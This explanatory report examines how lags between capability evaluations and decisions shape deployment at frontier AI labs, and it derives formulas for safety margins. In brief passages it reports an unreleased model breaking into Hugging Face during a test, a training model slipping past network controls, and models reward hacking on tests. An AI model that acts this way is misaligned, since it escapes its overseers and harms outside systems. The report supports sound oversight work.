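# How delays in capability evaluation results affect deployment decisions at frontier AI labs

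## How a test result becomes a deployment decision

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Senior people at the lab then use the results to decide whether to continue training the model, let staff work with it, offer it to customers or hold it back. A result goes through several steps and several groups of people before that decision, and each can delay it.

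A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. This report mostly covers evaluations of abilities that could cause severe harm. In a typical hacking evaluation, testers give the model a mock company network and record how far into it the model gets. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab's own rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, one way for a model to reach the top cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. A safety framework is the published set of rules that links evaluation results to safeguards and decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since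 adopted something similar.

Internal deployment means using a model inside the lab for work other than testing it. For example, OpenAI employees can give a model access to Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Release means making a model available to anyone outside the lab, whether to a dozen security firms in a preview or to every ChatGPT user. A release usually comes with a system card, the document in which the lab reports its tests and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which OpenAI concluded that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

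### The rules in force in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The original version, as GovAI describes it, set safeguards for each level of ability and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time, so a test result could trigger specific safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the thresholds but drops the fixed lists of safeguards for future models. Anthropic now argues case by case how much risk its models carry, using evaluation results as part of the argument. This gives decision-makers more discretion, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to say when a given result should have led to a change.

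OpenAI is partway through a similar change. It last published a full revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company did so because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The posts in the *Safety* section of OpenAI's newsroom from October 7 to November 9 include no replacement, and OpenAI still classified GPT-6.2 Astra by the High and Critical thresholds, so the company still seems to use the 2025 version. OpenAI also wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law, but that document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment.

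### From checkpoint to report

The process starts with a checkpoint, one of many versions of a model that engineers save during a long training run. A lab might test the checkpoint from the first of the month while training continues, so the result would apply to an older version of the model than the one that exists by the time anyone reads it.

Testers tend to run the quick tests first. OpenAI runs a suite of scalable evaluations and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a new threshold. Some of these tests can help rule a threshold out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also weighs expert red-teaming (specialists try to misuse the model on purpose), consultations, and outside evaluations that it calls resource-intensive. The quick scores can therefore arrive well before the evidence that would explain a worrying one. Some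 of the slower work now happens inside the lab but with outside staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the firms as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and OpenAI has promised its assessors whatever checkpoints, source code and training data each evaluation requires.

Test results depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best. OpenAI treats the ability measured in a one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because better techniques or better software around the model may draw out more later.

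Someone then has to work out what the scores mean. OpenAI calls its conclusion a holistic judgment, which includes how sound the tests were. Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded in the same note that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When results need this kind of judgment, a test may finish some time before anyone can say what it showed.

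The lab then writes a report. OpenAI writes two, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues review it for gaps and weak methods, and executives receive the draft with the reviewers' comments. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed, or if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research. In the second case, it allows itself 30 days from the finding. A Risk Report may also be up to 30 days out of date when it is published, because its coverage date can be that much earlier.

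### Who advises, who decides and who oversees

At OpenAI, both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a set of company leaders from different departments. The group assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. That committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its remit covers all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. When the for-profit company's directors make safety decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Two state attorneys general secured this condition when OpenAI restructured, according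 to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

OpenAI's more recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of November 18, is looser. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI writes only that it *may* take the determinations from these reviews to the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many the group sees. OpenAI has also dissolved its Preparedness team, a lower-level group that had monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and deserves some caution, but any older description of who does this work at OpenAI is probably out of date.

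Anthropic's policy has no counterpart to the Safety Advisory Group. The report and internal comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. They then promptly share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can call for outside review of a Risk Report. They need prior approval of the report from the board and the Trust only if the argument for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already create.

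The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual training and deployment decisions, presumably including the release of models between Risk Reports. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, it sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. Under the usual procedure, they therefore review the report after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

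The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. It lists three bodies that might approve the plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These are given as examples, and the framework doesn't specify which council makes the final decision. Google has since revised the framework, so the councils may have changed.

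### The decisions a result can inform

The effect of a late test result depends on what happens while people wait for it. A release needs someone's approval, so a result that comes two weeks late delays the launch by two weeks, provided the executives wait for it. But training runs, staff use of a model, and the availability of a product already on the market continue until someone stops them, so a two-week delay means two more weeks of exposure to whatever the test would have found.

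A test result can also affect whether a lab continues training a model. At OpenAI, a High finding blocks deployment until safeguards have reduced the risk enough, while a Critical finding also calls for safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It had also learned that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

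Evidence at this stage also comes from outside formal evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. IT之家 reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training slipped past network controls on September 20. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so nearly all the delay in stopping a run must now come from detecting a problem and deciding whether to act. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes reversing the default by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, so that training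 waits for evidence as a release does.

Internal use puts the lab's own code and systems at risk first. It also has no launch date, and a launch date often forces people to finish a report. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had allowed limited internal use of a model, then paused staff access after that use revealed failures its evaluations had missed.

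A release to a few customers is easier to correct than a general release, because the lab knows who the customers are and can cut them off. If a test result arrives a week into a small release, the lab can usually still act on it. Under Anthropic's 2024 rules for models that needed its stronger safeguards, general access required the safeguards to pass intensive red-teaming, but sufficiently trusted users could have the model under access controls and monitoring.

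Releasing a model to everyone leaves a lab much less room to act on late test results. Anyone can try to bypass the model's safeguards, and users keep what they have already learned or built even if the lab later closes access. The pressure not to wait is also greatest at this stage, with customers and competitors watching. OpenAI nonetheless held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

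The last decision is whether to withdraw or restrict a model after release, which depends on someone testing it again. OpenAI has committed to consider every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need an update, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. It may also run lighter tests when it has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. Users keep their access in the meantime, so if the new test is late, exposure to the model's risks grows with time and the number of customers.

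### What outsiders can and cannot see

Frontier labs publish their thresholds, the order of the steps, the titles of the people who decide and, in system cards, their conclusions. They publish little about timing, and none appears to disclose how long results take to reach its leaders. Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for publication and outside review, but not for getting a completed test's result to the chief executive. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such deadline either. OpenAI does set time limits for the automated monitors that watch its models at work. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff who cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes are supposed to pause the activity. These limits cover misbehaviour in progress and don't apply to capability evaluation results.

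The dates that labs publish cover only part of the process from test to decision. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 7, but the tests behind it may have finished earlier. The only delay Anthropic has quantified was in 2024, when it completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said it had used the extra time to improve elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The three-day figure covers only the delay in finishing the tests, so it doesn't show when executives read the results.

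OpenAI also did not identify the members of its Safety Advisory Group when it published the 2025 version of its framework, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted at the time. A spokesperson did say who led the group.

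## Measuring the delay and what it costs

Evaluation lag is the time between when a model version exists and when decision-makers have its results. A lab can measure it by recording a few dates. It should also record when leaders make the decision, because a report that sits unread for a week does as much harm as one that arrives a week late. The dates in this example are invented.

| Event | Date | Stage that ends here | Days |
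|---|---|---|---|
| Version saved | March 1 | | |
| Test started | March 7 | Waiting | 6 |
| Test finished | March 10 | Running | 3 |
| Analysis signed off | March 17 | Analysis | 7 |
| Report delivered | March 22 | Review | 5 |
| Decision made | March 25 | Decision, after the lag has ended | 3 |

The lag is 21 days, and the test ran for only three of them. The reporting delay, which is the part of the lag after the test finished, is 12 days. Doubling the computing power for testing would save this lab a day or two, while getting the reviewers together sooner might save most of a week. A lab that logged only the test would record a lag of three days and conclude that it had no problem.

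### How long each stage takes

Running the tests seems to be the quick part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an independent evaluator, tests a model on software tasks. Staff first get the model working with their systems, try it on a small set of tasks and choose the tools it will use. They then run each task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to start again. Several people then check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

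Skipping the checks would save time but make the results less accurate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party guide to these tests, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar figures for labs' own testing in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025). It says labs can finish mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days. Tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to causing serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, take from a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold. Worrying findings add more time. These estimates exclude any wait before testers receive the model. It is therefore reasonable to assume a lag of 21 days for a model that needs careful work, with two weeks for testing and analysis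 and a week for waiting and internal review.

The log also needs to identify the exact model version and the test settings. Incomplete records are common in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the evaluation. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, but that figure relies on estimates of the missing dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may also be more careful about which model they test, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the estimates. Labs presumably keep better records, but a log that gives a model's name without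 its version number would leave them with the same problem.

When a test has to be restarted, the log should keep the original start date. Otherwise, a test that took ten days because it failed twice before working will look like it took one day.

### What changes during the lag

A frozen model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay the same however long the evaluation report takes. If a lab tests the exact version it plans to release and lets no one but the testers use it until the result arrives, the lab loses only time. The risk comes from what the lab and its users do while the result is pending.

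While a lab waits for evaluation results, it may continue training the model, and the finished version can be much stronger than the checkpoint it tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A test run before this later work could miss much of what the finished model can do. The lab may also have started building a stronger successor by the time its leaders read the results.

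The Frontier Model Forum warns that elicitation also often improves quickly after a release, so abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which, on certain tasks, the choice of elicitation made a much bigger difference than the choice of model version.

Finally, staff or customers may already be using the model, so the log also needs the date of first use. If staff in the example start work with the model on March 5, they will have used it for 17 days before anyone senior knows what the test found. This is a drawback of the delay even if nobody ever trains a better version.

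### How old the latest result is

Growth through later checkpoints and successors is the part of the cost that a lab can estimate with a formula. Suppose a lab takes the newest version of its model every T days and tests it, and each result reaches the decision-makers L days after engineers saved that version. On the day a result arrives, it describes a model that is L days old. It remains the latest result for another T days, until the next one arrives, and by then its age is L + T. The age rises by one day per day in between, so:

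- age when a result arrives = L
- average age = L + T/2
- greatest age = L + T

If the ability in question doubles every D days, the newest version may be stronger than the tested one by a factor of 2^(age/D).

If a lab tests every 90 days, waits 21 days for each result, and works on an ability that doubles every 120 days, its latest result is 66 days old on average. The ability may have grown by a factor of 2^(66/120), or about 1.46, since the tested version. Just before the next result arrives, the latest one is 111 days old, and leaders could be making decisions about a model with 1.90 times the ability described in their report.

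Testing twice as often would help more than eliminating the reporting lag, which no lab could do completely. If the lab kept the 21-day lag but tested every 45 days instead of every 90, the worst case would be 66 days and growth of 1.46 times. If it still tested every 90 days but got every result instantly (L = 0), the worst case would be 90 days and growth of 1.68 times.

This advantage is mostly in the worst case. The average age would be 45 days with instant results and 43.5 days with tests twice as often. More generally, halving the interval reduces the worst-case age more than eliminating the lag does when L is less than half of T, and it reduces the average age more when L is less than a quarter of T. A lab that already tests every month and takes three weeks to report should therefore work on reporting faster.

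Testing twice as often also takes twice as many staff hours, and if T is shorter than L the lab has to run overlapping rounds. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. With the same 21-day lag and 120-day doubling time, that change would raise the worst case from 1.90 to about 3.2 times. Anthropic may still have been right, since a rushed test with poor elicitation can understate a model's ability by more than a few months of growth would add.

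Reporting speed still matters when a lab tests a finished model once before launch, because there is no regular interval to shorten.

### Turning the worst case into a safety margin

A lab that waits for a result to reach the threshold will usually act too late, because the model may have passed it since the test. It can allow for this by acting earlier. If the ability could grow 1.90 times before the next result arrives, the lab should act once a result reaches 1/1.90 of the threshold, or 53%. In general:

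action level = threshold ÷ 2^((L + T)/D)

Suppose a lab sets a threshold at the point where a model completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If the lab tested every 90 days, it would have to act when a result reached 21 hours, but testing every 45 days would let it wait until 27 hours. More frequent testing thus lets the lab develop its models further before it needs stronger safeguards, and pointing this out might be the easiest way to justify the expense to its executives.

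The lab also needs time to respond. If safeguards take 30 days to put in place and work on the model continues meanwhile, the lab should add that time to L and T in the exponent, which lowers the action level in the 90-day example from 21 hours to just under 18. The lab should also allow for better elicitation. If past retests of the same model with improved tools raised its score by a quarter, the lab should multiply the growth factor by 1.25, which on its own would lower the action level from 21 hours to about 17.

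The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave some buffer for better techniques, or treat a result as valid for a limited time. Both approaches can use the same calculation. With a 40-hour threshold and a 120-day doubling time, a result of 20 hours expires 120 days after engineers saved the tested version. A result of 30 hours expires after 50 days, and 21 of those days have passed when the report arrives. Executives may find an expiry date easier to follow than a growth factor, because it is the date after which they can no longer rely on the report.

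### How fast ability doubles

The best-known doubling times come from METR's task horizon, which measures how difficult a task a model can complete. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% task horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that it always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed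 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An exponential curve fits the history of these horizons much better than a straight line, which justifies using a doubling time. The doubling time depends on which models are in the sample. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. These figures predate METR's correction in March of a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. According to Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, METR's later results file gives about 129 days for models since 2023 and about 188 days for the full series.

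Here is how the worst case changes with D for the lab in the example.

| Doubling time | Tests every 90 days, 21-day lag | Tests every 90 days, no lag | Tests every 45 days, 21-day lag | Action level with 90-day tests and 21-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024, uncorrected) | 2.37 times | 2.02 | 1.67 | 42% of threshold |
| 120 days (the example) | 1.90 | 1.68 | 1.46 | 53% |
| 129 days (since 2023) | 1.82 | 1.62 | 1.43 | 55% |
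| 188 days (since 2019) | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 66% |

The choice of D changes the size of the margin a good deal but not which schedule is better, so a lab can decide to test more often without first settling how fast AI is improving. It does need to choose a value of D to set its action level, and even the 129-day estimate is uncertain. Metavert gives a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, which puts worst-case growth between 1.6 and 2.1 times.

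There are arguments for a longer doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, presents the January update as evidence of faster growth but predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He also argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models handling far shorter tasks, and improving more slowly, than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If ability took a full year to double, the worst case in the example would be a factor of only 1.23.

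Company data show that agents' performance on real work lags behind the benchmark but is improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These percentages can't be used directly in the formula, because a success rate can't keep doubling, but they hardly suggest that a lab could rely on year-old results. Naam's objection probably also matters less for dangerous abilities such as hacking, where the attacker usually knows whether a break-in worked, than for research, which involves vague goals and arguments about quality.

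On the other hand, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR estimated Anthropic's progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier. A doubling time of 60 days would raise the worst case to 3.6 times. For a safety margin, it makes sense to lean towards the shorter estimates, because an estimate of D that is too short only leads the lab to add safeguards or retest sooner than it had to, while one that is too long can let a model cross the threshold without anyone knowing.

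### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes smooth growth, but ability can jump from one version to the next. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a task horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. A doubling time of 120 days would have predicted slightly under eight, so a margin set from the trend would have been too small for this release. The post's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, and the best model was halfway there by February.

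Some of that jump may be measurement error. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little data to set an upper limit. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

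This uncertainty is much larger than the effect of the lag. The top of the interval is 5.5 times the central estimate, while cutting a week from the lag reduces worst-case growth by about 4% when D is 120 days. For the strongest models, a lab would probably gain more from adding harder tasks to its tests than from speeding up its reports. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a lab could not use those tasks to apply the example's 21-hour action level. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

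Equal multiples on the scale also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A margin of half the threshold could represent months of work at one point on the scale and very little at another.

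Many thresholds have no such scale. For example, it's not clear what 53% of OpenAI's top cyber tier would mean. A lab would first have to break the ability into steps or build tasks of increasing difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to do this, and that partial credit on hard tasks might give them earlier warning.

The most serious problem for a lab in the middle of a training run is that METR's trend tracks the best score so far among models from competing companies, arranged by release date, rather than one model's progress during training. The trend's growth reflects new designs, more data and larger computing budgets as well as training time. A single model might improve quickly during one week of reinforcement learning and hardly at all over the following month, and the public trend would not show this. A lab can estimate its own model's rate of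 improvement by running the same quick tests on several checkpoints from the run. The Forum cautions that early checkpoints are a poor guide to a model's final abilities, so the lab would need to update its estimate as training continues, especially when it changes the training method.

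## When to test and how long testers get

Testing an early version of a model gets results to decision-makers sooner, but those results come from a different version than the one the lab releases. How much this matters depends on what changes in the meantime and how long the tests take. A lab has to decide which version its testers get, how long they can use it, and what should prompt a retest.

### Which version to test

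Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on June 30 and could give its testers any of the versions below. The dates are invented.

| Version tested | Days before launch | What the tests may miss | How to check the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, saved May 11 | 50 | Everything the model learns in the rest of its training | Repeat the quick tests on later checkpoints and follow the scores |
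| Near-final version, saved June 2 | 28 | Gains from the last training and from new tools or settings | Run the same tests on both versions and list every change |
| Exact version for release, saved June 20 | 10 | Anything that takes longer than ten days to find | Confirm the version number and settings |

The early checkpoint gives testers seven weeks, but a low score on it is much weaker evidence than a high one. If the May version can already break into a mock company network, the finished model very probably can too, and the lab has gained several weeks to prepare safeguards. If it fails, the lab has learned little about the June model. When OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company selects a checkpoint to put through the process in its Preparedness Framework.

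Testing a near-final version is a compromise because the model can still change before release. In the last few weeks, a lab might finish reinforcement learning, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and connect it to a web browser or a program that runs code. Refusal training mostly hides abilities that the model still has, but more reinforcement learning and better tools can add new ones, so the lab should worry most about those two changes, even when they use little computing power.

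Testing the exact version to be released removes any doubt that the tested and released models match, but ten days is too short for slow work. The released model will also refuse many of the test questions, so its score will understate what someone could do after getting past the refusals. OpenAI therefore runs its capability evaluations on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be a separate variant of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "helpful-only" version without harmlessness training. A lab that says it tested the final model may therefore have tested a closely related variant. Labs need to test the variant to measure ability and the released version to see whether the safeguards hold.

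The lab in the example could start the slow tests on the May checkpoint, run the full set on the June 2 version, and repeat the quick automated tests on the June 20 version. The last step should fit into ten days, since the Frontier Model Forum estimates that labs can finish mostly automated comparisons within days. If scores jump in the repeated tests, the launch has to wait for more testing. Executives should agree to this condition in May, because they will find it much harder to accept a delay on June 28.

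### Checking that the versions match

The simplest check is to give both versions the same quick tests and compare their scores. Suppose the near-final version passes 80 of 200 tasks (40%) and the release version passes 88 (44%). The four-point difference could be a real gain or luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and n is the number of attempts by each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about:

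1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 200 attempts per version, the margin is 9.7 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 14. With ten attempts at each task, or 2,000 per version, the margin falls to 3.1 points and the range becomes a gain of 1 to 7. The formula treats every attempt as independent, so it tends to overstate the margin when both versions attempt the same tasks. The margin applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

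A lab should decide beforehand how large a gain it will accept without repeating the full evaluation. If the limit is 8 points, the first comparison fails, because a gain of 14 points is still possible, and the second passes. The lab should not rely on statistical significance alone. The difference isn't significant with 200 attempts, and a lab using that rule could treat two quite different models as the same because it ran too few tests.

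If both versions already pass 98% of the quick tests, a large gain in ability would barely show in the scores. The lab should therefore also list what changed between the versions, including training data, tools, time allowed for reasoning and instructions to the model. If the last weeks of training included a lot of security work, the lab should repeat the hacking evaluations regardless of the quick-test scores.

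### What sets off a new round of tests

A lab needs a rule for when old results no longer count. The rule might depend on training compute, the calendar, a jump in scores or a planned release. Anthropic's earlier policy combined several of these. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which it replaced in February 2026, staff first ran a preliminary assessment. They asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard in either of two ways:

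- Its performance on automated tests in risky areas was higher by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so a lab that doubles both raises its effective compute fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates a year's normal progress with a ninefold rise, made up of a threefold rise in each part. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would have applied first. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the fourfold rule would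 apply first, in under four months.

Anthropic counted months under the calendar rule partly because it had no metric for how much fine-tuning and better prompting had added to a model. A rule based only on computing power would miss much of this progress. OpenAI made a related point in 2025, explaining that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often and sometimes without a major new training run.

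Anthropic confirms on its policy page that it overran the calendar deadline by three days in 2024 and that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. The delay was trivial for safety, because ability would grow by less than 2% in three days at the 120-day doubling time used earlier.

A more serious admission on the same page is that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold scaling buffer its policy called for. The buffer was meant to leave room for growth before the next test. Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions because it had no techniques that could predict the buffer with confidence. It judged the risk minimal at the time but conceded that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Without them, nobody can be sure that a model will stay below a threshold until a fourfold rise in compute triggers the next round of tests.

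The current policy has no compute multiple. Anthropic must include evaluation results for every model in a Risk Report's scope, so the report schedule limits how long it can go without presenting them. The scope covers all public models and any internal models that Anthropic finds significantly riskier than earlier ones, including at least those it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is "significantly" more capable or riskier. Because the policy sets no numerical threshold for this, staff can respond to gains that a formula would miss, but it is hard for outsiders to show that they should have acted sooner. The next Risk Report must at least review decisions to use such models internally and discuss whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

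OpenAI's triggers depend mainly on deployment. Its Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. The examples OpenAI lists are:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents for internal use only
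- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

The last item is circular, since OpenAI has to test an update to find out that it is unexpectedly capable. In practice, OpenAI would have to run quick tests on every update first, then the fuller process if the scores stand out. The third item is easy to overlook, but a model that was safe to offer through a chat window could become more dangerous when customers can retrain it, even if OpenAI hasn't changed its weights. When it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

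OpenAI's newer stage-by-stage safety reviews also treat a move to internal or external deployment as a trigger. The company has proposed that leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI considers perplexity the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model and suggests combining it with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A lab can calculate it with little compute for any checkpoint, which would make it a useful early signal. But it would be a poor replacement for dangerous capability tests, because models with the same perplexity can differ a lot in their hacking or biology skills, especially after different reinforcement learning.

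The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in a passage quoted by AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions. A company can skip external testing if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator, or if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, so a clear jump in scores would make it harder to claim.

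No single trigger catches every way a model can become more dangerous, so it makes sense to use several and start a full round of testing when the first one is met. For example, a lab could run quick tests on a checkpoint every week and begin a full round when scores rise by a set amount, when a maximum number of days has passed since the last one, or before it gives the model new users or tools. The maximum number of days is the testing interval in the result-age formula, and the other triggers can only shorten it.

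### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said the tests were less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless", arguing that the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

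According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as fine-tuning a model on custom data to see whether it could then help develop a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. As supporting evidence, The Decoder cites OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, which mentions a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning but gives no such result for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then developed further.

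OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework.

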